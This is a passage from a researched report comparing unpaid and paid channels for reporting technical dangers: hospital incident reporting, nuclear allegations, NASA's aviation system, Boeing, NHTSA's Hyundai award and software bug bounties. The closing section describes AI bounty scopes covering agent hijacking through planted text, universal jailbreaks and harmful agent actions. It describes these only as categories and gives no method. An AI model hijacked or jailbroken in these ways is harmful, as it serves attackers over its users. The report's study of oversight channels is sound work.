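Nurses, reactor operators and pilots have reported technical dangers for decades without being paid for their reports. Much of what they report breaks no law and takes expertise to judge, as with many concerns about AI models. Researchers can also count nearly all the problems in hospitals, which they can't do with fraud, because a doctor can find harm in a patient's records whether or not anybody reported it.

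### How much harm hospital staff report

US hospitals that treat patients on Medicare must track harm to patients, and they rely heavily on staff to file incident reports. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an internal watchdog, tested how much of the harm these reports capture. The study started from a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses looked through the records for signs of harm, coders checked insurance claims for conditions that the patient had not had on arrival, and reviewers picked out patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the records of the 420 cases flagged by at least one of these checks. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through a mistake.

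The inspector general described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its reporting systems had captured it. Hospitals responded about 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or about 14%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Some hospitals may have failed to find or hand over a report after two years, which would make the true share higher. But the doctors could count only harm that appeared in the records, and other harm probably led to few reports, which would make the true share lower.

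Employees' tips exposed about 24% of the discovered frauds in ACFE's study. If companies discover a third of such frauds, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for a different kind of corporate fraud, employees' tips expose about 8% of all frauds. The hospitals' result may therefore be fairly normal for an internal channel, and other industries may look better only because nobody has checked their records the same way.

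Staff were no more likely to report an event when it caused serious harm. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

The HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
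|---|---|
| Staff usually report this kind of event but did not this time | 25% |
| Nobody could see an error | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was slight, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| The event is common in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient went home | 5% |
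| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Staff did not see the event as reportable, for no stated reason | 2% |

In most cases, then, administrators thought that staff had not recognised the event as reportable. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of the 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals often train staff to report falls, whereas a catheter infection develops gradually and staff may come to see it as a normal part of care. An AI developer that asks for "safety concerns" without giving examples could similarly get many reports of sudden failures and few of tests that have slowly become less thorough.

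The explanations are guesses by administrators, who may prefer to think that staff misunderstood the rules rather than feared blame. The table does not list fear as an explanation. For the 25% of events that staff did not report but normally would, administrators suspected that people were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. Even if staff had reported all of these, the hospitals would have captured only 38% of the harm.

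The inspector general later repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the 266 harm events in the survey, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. TechTarget describes the fall from 86% to 49% as an improvement, but it is probably a smaller one than those figures suggest. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* counts only 94 events (35%) that hospitals had definitely captured, so the share they captured was between 35% and 51%.

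The later study also counted events that hospitals detected through other surveillance systems, which may find an infection without anybody reporting it, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from staff reports. Definitions of harm were still a problem, since staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

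A legal duty to report events to an outside body did not help much. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but hospitals reported only 5. Hospitals also could not report events they had never captured, so an outside body that relies on employers to pass on reports will miss whatever the internal channel misses.

### Two routes for nuclear workers

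A worker who sees a danger at a US nuclear plant can take it to the plant's employee concerns program, an internal channel separate from the worker's own managers. The worker can also make an allegation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plant. The NRC pays no reward. It has inspectors based at the plants, so it can check many technical claims itself.

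The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before. The median reactor site had three. A specialist agency can manage this number, which is far smaller than the thousands of tips the SEC receives. The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed that year and 39% of those about other users of radioactive materials, although some of the latter were still open. The five-year averages were 22% and 47%.

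The reactor rate is well below the 44% at the median company hotline, perhaps partly because the largest single category of concern was retaliation, which is hard to prove and which the NRC calls discrimination. Wrongdoing was a larger category only if it includes falsified records and counterfeit parts, which the NRC classifies separately. Plant owners reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns, so the NRC's figures do not come only from workers who no longer trusted their employer.

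Of the retaliation concerns about reactors, 41% met the NRC's initial test, which required the worker to offer facts suggesting that managers knew about a safety concern and punished someone at least partly for raising it. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It had closed 26% of the concerns that met the test, and in 83% of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Some of these workers may have settled with their employers, and others may have wanted to move on. Investigations of retaliation increased in fiscal 2025 but remained well below their level before the pandemic, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

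The NRC can also act without proving that a manager punished anyone. If it finds that a whole group of workers feels discouraged from raising safety concerns, it calls this a chilled work environment and may send the owner a chilling effect letter. The letter is meant to ensure that the owner acts to make workers feel free to speak up. The SEC's rule against agreements that silence employees works similarly.

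The NRC sent no such letters in 2024, although it confirmed that the operations department at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida had a chilled work environment. Allegations from people at the site had risen from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. After interviewing about 75 people in the department, inspectors concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The 12 people inspectors spoke to in other departments felt free to raise concerns, but most hesitated to use the employee concerns program.

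The plant's owner had seen no retaliation concerns at Saint Lucie that year, while the NRC received six. The NRC did not substantiate any of them, but from the plant's own figures alone, the owner would not have known that anyone was complaining of retaliation. Allegations then fell to 3 in 2025, according to NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Managers probably improved, since inspectors who returned in March 2025 and spoke to 29 people found no new problems, though the drop could also mean that workers had given up.

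The nuclear industry's best-known failure of an internal channel happened at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, warned the owner that crews were routinely moving a reactor's entire core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis did not allow for this, but the practice shortened shutdowns and saved money. After the company had resisted for well over a year, Galatis went to the NRC, where some staff had known about the practice for years. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By that spring all three reactors were out of service, and in October the NRC ordered the owner to let an independent third party oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns.

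Millstone's owner gained from the practice that Galatis reported, as an AI developer might gain from releasing a model early. The case shows that an expert regulator may ignore a problem it has become used to. The NRC received one to three allegations about Millstone each year from 2022 to 2025, which is normal for a reactor site.

### NASA's aviation reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but United shared the details only with its own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975, and the space agency NASA has received the reports since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System works.

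Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report, and two analysts screen it within five working days. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it, removes everything else that could identify the pilot, and destroys the original. The remaining account may go into a public database.

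If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, the pilot can use the returned strip to prove they filed a report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days and must not have committed another violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence.

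NASA says the FAA and the federal railway regulator, which has a similar system, chose it as an independent third party because the public trusts it. A pilot may not want to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licence, or to the airline that pays them, but NASA has no such power over them.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023. According to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, it has recently received more than 10,000 a month, and over 2.3 million in total since 1976. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but some alerts clearly work. After one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

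Nobody knows how many of the reports are false. NASA's analysts can ask the reporter questions, but they do not investigate the event as the NRC would, and once they have destroyed the original, nobody can ask the reporter anything more. This matters little for a report of a wrong symbol on a chart, which anyone can check, but more for a report of what two people said in a cockpit, since the reporter may leave out their own part in the mistake.

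The number of reports also can't show how often a problem occurs. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic grounded many flights. Since immunity is most useful to people who have broken a rule, the database probably contains too many reports of minor violations and too few of hazards that put nobody's licence at risk.

Removing names would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but perhaps only five people know that a developer skipped a particular test. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most small companies that use radioactive materials, partly because an employer with few staff could more easily work out who had complained.

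### Boeing's Speak Up channel

Boeing also asks its staff to report dangers to aircraft, but through an internal channel called Speak Up. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress required an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews, examined seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel's final report, describes a gap between senior managers and other staff. Employees questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation.

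Employees told the panel that they did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and would rather talk to their managers, according to Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024). But the panel also found that managers' conflicts of interest made employees fear retaliation and hesitate to report safety concerns, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022.

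More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing had moved these employees away from the design teams to make them more independent. An FAA-appointed panel approved of the change but found that managers could still punish them through pay and through the rankings that decide who is sent home first when work is short. Some employees said they did not get an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The panel did not estimate how common such experiences were.

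In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 six minutes after take-off. Boeing then urged its staff to use Speak Up. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) says submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. The increase for all of 2024 was 220%, but Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports. If both figures count the same kind of report and reports arrived evenly through 2023, volume was at least 6 times the 2023 level in January and February and at most about 2.6 times for the rest of the year. The surge faded, but staff continued to report more than before.

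The increase may reflect greater trust, more problems or simply Boeing's urging, but it came too late to prevent the accident. Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the previous two years and had not identified risks in advance, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* describes changes to Speak Up meant to improve confidentiality and transparency. Their success depends on whether employees now believe their names will be kept confidential.

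### Why people report without payment

No study has varied the features of these channels one at a time, so any account of why people use them is partly guesswork. The clearest incentive is immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident risks a licence suspension, and a report to NASA removes most of that risk. To the reporter, immunity works much like an award, because it offers something valuable that silence does not. Many pilots probably file partly as insurance, so the huge number of reports is weak evidence that people will report out of public spirit alone.

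Immunity of this kind helps only people who have made a mistake themselves. It could encourage an AI engineer to admit accidentally connecting a test model to the internet, but it would not help a colleague who saw executives deliberately release a dangerous model, because that colleague needs protection from the employer.

An independent recipient matters more in that case. At Saint Lucie, workers who feared retaliation took their concerns to the NRC, while the plant's owner received none. Boeing's employees doubted that a channel run by their employer would keep their names secret. Independence isn't enough by itself, as Millstone showed, and NASA's system depends on analysts who understand pilots' reports.

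People also need to see that their reports lead to action. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported, but changed their policies after only 5. In the second, they investigated few of the events they had captured, and fewer still led to improvements, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. ArcaMax reports that Boeing's staff often did not know whether anyone had resolved the problems they raised. The expert panel noticed that Boeing, whose slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", paid attention to speaking but little or none to seeking and listening. NASA does not tell individual pilots what came of their reports, since it no longer knows who they are, but it has sent the aviation community a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports since 1979.

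## The US award for reporting car defects

Engineers at carmakers can earn a reward for reporting technical dangers, unlike nuclear workers and pilots. Since December 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, has been able to pay insiders who reveal dangerous defects. By March 2026 it had listed a single award, of $24.3 million. NHTSA keeps the recipient's name secret, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identifies him as Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer.

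### What Kim found

Kim joined Hyundai in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning, according to Taipei Times (2017). In 2015 he moved to the Quality Strategy team, which decides on recalls. That year Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata sedans in the United States, saying that manufacturing flaws could make the engine stall. Parts such as connecting rods were breaking inside the engines. In the worst cases, the broken parts punctured the engine block, and oil leaked out and caught fire.

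Kim said that the engine's design was also at fault, citing a report from his team to management. A design flaw can cost much more to fix because it can affect every car with that engine, whereas a manufacturing flaw affects only the cars built while it lasted. Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented Kim, says Hyundai made several design changes that the team recommended but ignored its recommendation for a full recall.

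Hyundai denied Kim's allegations and said it had been monitoring the problems before he raised them. It also obtained an injunction that kept reporters from reading the team's report, but NHTSA did see documents from the team. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award*, NHTSA accepts that Kim took his concerns to others at the company, who rebuffed him, but it does not mention a hotline. In *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"*, Moon quotes Kim as saying that people at Hyundai defended its recall practices as "tax avoidance, not tax evasion".

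### Disclosure, dismissal and recalls

In August 2016 Kim went to NHTSA's office in Washington and gave the agency 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other faults. He later shared his concerns with South Korean regulators and journalists. Hyundai fired him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media. A South Korean government body then ruled in Kim's favour under the country's whistleblower law. Hyundai reinstated him but disputed the ruling.

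Constantine Cannon says Hyundai also filed a criminal complaint, that the authorities repeatedly raided Kim's home before prosecutors dropped the case, and that he could not find another job. The firm was on Kim's side, and its account omits the reinstatement. Even by Hyundai's account, it fired Kim for disclosing company information. In May 2017 Kim predicted that he would be the first and last whistleblower in South Korea's car industry, because "There are just too many things to lose".

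The recalls came long before the award. By May 2017 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had voluntarily recalled 1.5 million vehicles in North America and South Korea over the engine defect, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). That month South Korea also ordered them to recall 240,000 vehicles, the first compulsory recall for either company. The order covered five other faults, out of the 32 problems Kim had reported to South Korean regulators.

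Constantine Cannon probably overstates the number when it credits Kim with forcing the recall of over 1.6 million vehicles. NHTSA's figure of 1.6 million appears to include the Sonatas that Hyundai recalled in 2015, the year before Kim's visit, because the later penalties also covered that recall. Excluding those Sonatas would leave about 1.1 million vehicles, and the companies might eventually have recalled some of those anyway.

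### The penalties and the award

NHTSA opened investigations of both companies in May 2017, nine months after Kim's first visit. They settled in November 2020, agreeing to penalties of $210 million. NHTSA alleged that they had recalled vehicles too late and given it inaccurate information. It did not need to finish studying the engine to make that case, and a separate engineering analysis was still under way when it summarised the Hyundai settlement.

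The companies had to pay less than half of the $210 million in cash.

| | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government in January 2021 | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| To be spent on safety improvements | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Due only if the company broke the rules again or breached the settlement | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
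| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

In November 2021, a little over five years after Kim's first visit, NHTSA awarded him 30% of the $81 million, the highest share the law allows. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, 30% of the cash and safety spending combined. NHTSA refused because the law limits awards to a share of the money the agency collects. It added that it collects 30% or less of the total in some settlements, so Kim's method could make it pay out more than it received.

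NHTSA's reading of the law looks correct, but it sets the reporter's interests against the public's. When a company spends $10 million on a test laboratory instead of paying it as a fine, the reporter can lose $3 million. NHTSA did promise Kim 30% of any safety money that the companies failed to spend and had to hand over.

### Who can claim, and for what

Congress created the program in the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015. Like the SEC, NHTSA pays 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Current and former employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can qualify, including those outside the United States. Directors, compliance officers and internal auditors can also qualify, but ordinary car owners cannot.

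The report must concern a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a breach of the reporting rules that is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. A dangerous defect therefore qualifies even if nobody has broken the law, but the award still depends on a penalty. If an engineer reports a steering fault and the company recalls the cars at once, the engineer receives nothing, even though the report may save lives. The engineer could receive up to $6 million if the company instead hid the fault for two years and paid a $20 million fine.

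The penalty must also come under the car safety law. A fine for wire fraud over the same defect does not count. Law firms that represent whistleblowers objected that an award would then depend on which law the government chose to use. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2024), NHTSA acknowledged the concern but said that the statute left it no choice.

To qualify for an award, the whistleblower also has to contact NHTSA directly. One of the law firms cited a whistleblower at the airbag maker Takata who had gone to the press, the Justice Department and the FBI. NHTSA replied that people can go to other bodies as well, but that the law allows awards only for those who bring their information to NHTSA. Constantine Cannon represents two Takata whistleblowers, one of them a chemical engineer who had warned executives that an unstable airbag propellant would kill people.

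Even someone who meets every condition may receive nothing, because Congress let NHTSA decide whether to pay at all. The SEC, by contrast, must pay claimants who qualify. NHTSA says it needs its discretion for rare circumstances and that potential whistleblowers should not worry about it. That may be true, but an engineer has only one past decision to judge by.

Confidentiality is uncertain too. The law requires NHTSA to protect the identity of people who report a serious danger. If the agency decides the danger is less serious, it generally intends to keep the person's name secret but does not consider itself required to. An engineer with a disputed safety concern can't know in advance whether the agency will consider it serious enough.

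To discourage false reports, NHTSA requires people to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. Anyone who knowingly lies loses the award and can be prosecuted, but an engineer who makes an honest mistake risks neither.

Congress set a June 2017 deadline for these rules, according to Constantine Cannon, but NHTSA did not publish the final version until December 2024. The rules took effect in January 2025, but NHTSA delayed enforcing them until 20 March so that newly appointed officials could review them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). Kim could be paid earlier because the law allowed awards before the rules were final (Mayer Brown, 2024).

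### Telling the employer as a condition of the award

NHTSA, unlike the SEC, can deny an award to someone who did not report internally. This requirement applies if the company has an internal channel that protects people who use it from retaliation. It does not apply if the person reasonably believed that using the channel would lead to retaliation, or that the company already knew of the problem, had received a report about it or was investigating it. NHTSA can also waive the requirement for good cause.

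These exceptions cover most deliberate cover-ups, since managers who are hiding a defect already know about it. The condition matters mainly when an engineer finds a defect that managers may not know about, which is also when an internal report is most likely to get it fixed.

Carmakers and their suppliers wanted a stricter rule. Hyundai proposed requiring whistleblowers to give the manufacturer a fixed period to act before contacting NHTSA. A suppliers' association wanted whistleblowers to tell the manufacturer first in every case. NHTSA rejected both ideas, pointing out that a company can fix a problem just as quickly if the agency also knows about it.

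A call to the company's hotline will generally satisfy the final rule, which sets no waiting period, so an engineer could apparently report to the company and to NHTSA on the same day. Managers would then have no time to buy the engineer's silence, which was the danger in the model by Buccirossi and his co-authors, and the company would still get an early warning.

### One award from about 300 tips

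NHTSA had received about 300 possible whistleblower submissions by the time it issued the final rule, or about 33 a year. One award from 300 submissions is a rate of 0.3%, about the same as the SEC's rough rate in fiscal 2025. The award averages $81,000 per submission, more than the SEC's average in any of the three years covered earlier, but one person received all of it.

The count of 300 comes from the rule's estimate of paperwork costs and is imprecise, because NHTSA had no required form and took a broad view of which letters, calls and questionnaires to include. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* web page lists awards but not the number of tips. Neither the page nor the rule gives the share of tips that were true, or the share that led to an investigation or a recall. The program therefore provides no evidence on how many false reports a reward for technical safety information attracts.

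As with the SEC, the small number of awards does not necessarily mean the tips were poor. NHTSA expected to collect more than $1 million in only one or two cases a year, and some past years had none.

Kim's case also doesn't show that money brings engineers forward. He went to NHTSA eight months after the law passed, when the agency had never paid an award, and he has said he wanted to end illegal recall practices at Hyundai. The prospect of an award may have helped, but one person's case isn't enough to tell. It is also too early to tell whether his $24.3 million award encouraged others. An engineer who read about it in November 2021 and went to NHTSA immediately would not be paid until early 2027 if the case took as long as Kim's.

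The case is much better evidence that an insider can help a technical regulator. NHTSA called Kim's information the "cornerstone" of its action against the companies and said it probably would not have learned some of it otherwise.

### Why Kim's claim could be proved

Kim had documents from the team that made recall decisions, and over several years he explained to investigators how Hyundai's head office in South Korea worked. This helped NHTSA disprove Kia's explanation for not recalling cars sooner. Frontier AI developers also keep test results and internal messages that could show what managers knew. An AI engineer could hand these over as Kim did, but would risk a similar accusation of leaking secrets.

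Those documents also mattered because the law requires carmakers to recall dangerous vehicles in good time and report defects accurately. NHTSA could therefore compare when the companies knew of the defect with when they acted. US developers have no general duty to recall a dangerous AI model, although laws such as California's SB 53 impose narrower duties. Without such a duty, a memo showing that executives knew of a danger might prove only that they took a risk the law allowed.

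Finally, Kim could take his evidence to NHTSA, an agency with expertise in engines. A lawyer there reads each submission and passes it to investigators, who can demand records from the company and do their own engineering analysis. The US has no AI regulator with both the expertise to investigate a model and the power to penalise a company for recalling it late.

Frontier AI also changes faster than cars. Many of the affected cars were still on the road when NHTSA opened its investigations, so a recall could prevent fires. Nine months after a warning about an AI model, the developer might already have replaced that model with a more capable one.

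## Bug bounties for software and AI models

Only people in the car industry can claim NHTSA's award, but many software companies pay anyone who finds a flaw in their products. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, a security company's account of its own program, traces the idea to 1995, when Netscape invited outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in an early version of its browser. HackerOne runs bounties for others, and its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts payments through its platform at $81 million for 84,900 valid reports.

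### From report to payment

A company starts by publishing a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. It usually also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. The promise binds only the company, so it can't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or from another company whose systems the test disturbs.

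In May 2020, researchers at the German company Code White found a serious flaw in Sophos's firewall and reported it late one evening. Sophos replied in just over an hour, reproduced the flaw by the middle of the next day and sent customers a first fix that day. The researchers then found a possible way around it, so Sophos released a second fix. They published their account in July, at a time agreed with Sophos.

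Once a company has reproduced a flaw, it rates the severity, which largely determines the payment. The advertised maximum is a poor guide to what researchers earn. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025, but its largest payment that year was $8,000. About 420 researchers took part and Sophos paid for about 52 reports, so well over 80% of the researchers earned nothing.

Since December 2017, Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or 19%. The other 81% include duplicates, flaws the company already knew about and flaws outside the scope, so not all of them were false. These figures can't be used to calculate a surfaced share because they leave out the flaws that Sophos found itself.

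The company that pays the bounty also judges the report, and it saves money whenever it calls a flaw minor, out of scope or already known. Sophos gives researchers' disputes over such decisions as one reason for using an outside platform, Bugcrowd. But companies are the platform's customers, so it isn't neutral. The open-source project curl is more transparent about its decisions. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security team explains every rejection, and the project publishes reports once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can check whether it was fair.

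Researchers have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. In a talk about curl, a speaker said that hopes of a large payment are "why every report is labeled critical", according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. HackerOne lowers a researcher's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable. According to *curl bug-bounty stats*, this deters some weak reports but also leads some people to argue for a more favorable label.

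A true report can also come from someone with bad motives. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to an anonymous researcher for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Sophos later suspected that the researcher might be connected to the attackers, but could not prove it. This case is close to what the UK regulators had worried about, that rewards would tempt people to arrange wrongdoing in order to report it.

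### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Billions of devices use curl, a free tool for transferring data. Its bug bounty began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. An outside fund had paid the rewards for many years, so curl had little financial reason to reject reports.

In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted convincing but unchecked reports written by AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

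The project had tried gentler measures first. LWN reports that the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but did not stop them.

Stenberg blamed the money for much of the problem, which is plausible, but payment alone can't explain why curl suffered so much. According to HackerOne's figures, comparable open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had not seen a meaningful increase in reports.

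Other programs later had similar trouble. Reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most proved false, according to the Financial Times article *‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes*. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty. It said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google kept some other reporting routes open, including its bounty for cloud products, and promised an update in early 2027.

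AI lets thousands of people send weak reports that look like expert work, whereas two people sent many of the SEC's tips. One submission to Sophos was so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it before finding that someone had made it up. Confirming a reproducible flaw is easy, but showing that a detailed report is false can take much longer.

### GitHub's two programs

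The code-hosting company GitHub also faced a growing queue. It kept its public bounty but made it less attractive, and introduced separate payments for the public and for invited researchers from 27 July (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

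GitHub cut public bug bounty payments by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A researcher can qualify for the invited VIP group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

The lower payments probably matter less than the new limit on submissions. If an AI-written report costs $5 to produce and has a 1 in 200 chance of earning the top payment, cutting that payment from $20,000 to $10,000 lowers the expected payment from $100 to $50, so sending more reports remains profitable. GitHub therefore also limits researchers without a good enough record to at most four submissions at first. This limits the damage one account can do, although people can open new accounts.

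The disadvantage is that someone without an invitation who finds a critical flaw now earns a third or less of what an invited researcher would. An AI developer with similar rules could discourage reports from a biologist who notices something alarming but has never taken part in a bounty.

### Better reports, and too many of them

AI-assisted reports to curl improved suddenly in March 2026, when the project returned to HackerOne without offering money. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16%. Reports were arriving at about double the rate of 2025, which was more than double the rate of earlier years.

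Suppose curl used to receive 100 reports a year, of which 15 described real vulnerabilities. On Stenberg's figures, it would have received at least 200 in 2025, fewer than 5% of them real, and would receive about 400 a year at the 2026 rate, about 62 of them real. The share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities is back to its old level, but the number of other reports has risen from 85 to about 338 a year. Some of these are still useful, since around 43% of all reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

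Ending payments may have helped by removing the incentive to send junk, but Stenberg credits better AI tools. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. HackerOne's chief executive also said higher-quality AI-assisted reports had recently increased, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google's experience in October shows that the improvement was not universal. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which fits the theory that money attracts weak reports, though the two programs differ in many other ways.

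AI tools can also produce very few false reports when someone filters their output. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

Even valid reports can overwhelm the people who handle them. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Stenberg said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October, the team released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once. Volunteers can reasonably take such a break, but an AI developer could hardly ignore reports of biological misuse for a month.

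Sophos suggests automating much of the checking. A computer could install a clean copy of the product, run the researcher's demonstration and confirm or reject the claim before any person reads it. A company could also plant fake flaws that honest research would not turn up, to help identify people who send unchecked or dishonest reports. An AI developer could just as easily replay a reported prompt hundreds of times, but it might still need a biologist to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

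### Bounties for dangerous model behaviour

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023, hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within a day, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). The program covered security flaws but not unsafe answers from the models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

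OpenAI has since partly changed its position. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers AI agents that take harmful actions, agents that an attacker can hijack by planting text for them to read, and leaks of OpenAI's confidential information. It excludes jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a model give answers it should refuse. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and discrete steps would fix them. A dangerous ability with no simple fix could therefore fall outside the scope, even though it may be worse than a flaw OpenAI can fix quickly.

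OpenAI and Anthropic have separate bounty programs for dangerous biology answers. These pay for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The table combines OpenAI's terms with the Anthropic and Google terms described in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Program | What it pays for | Top payment |
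|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful or hijacked agents, leaks of confidential information | $7,500 |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, theft of model weights | $20,000 |

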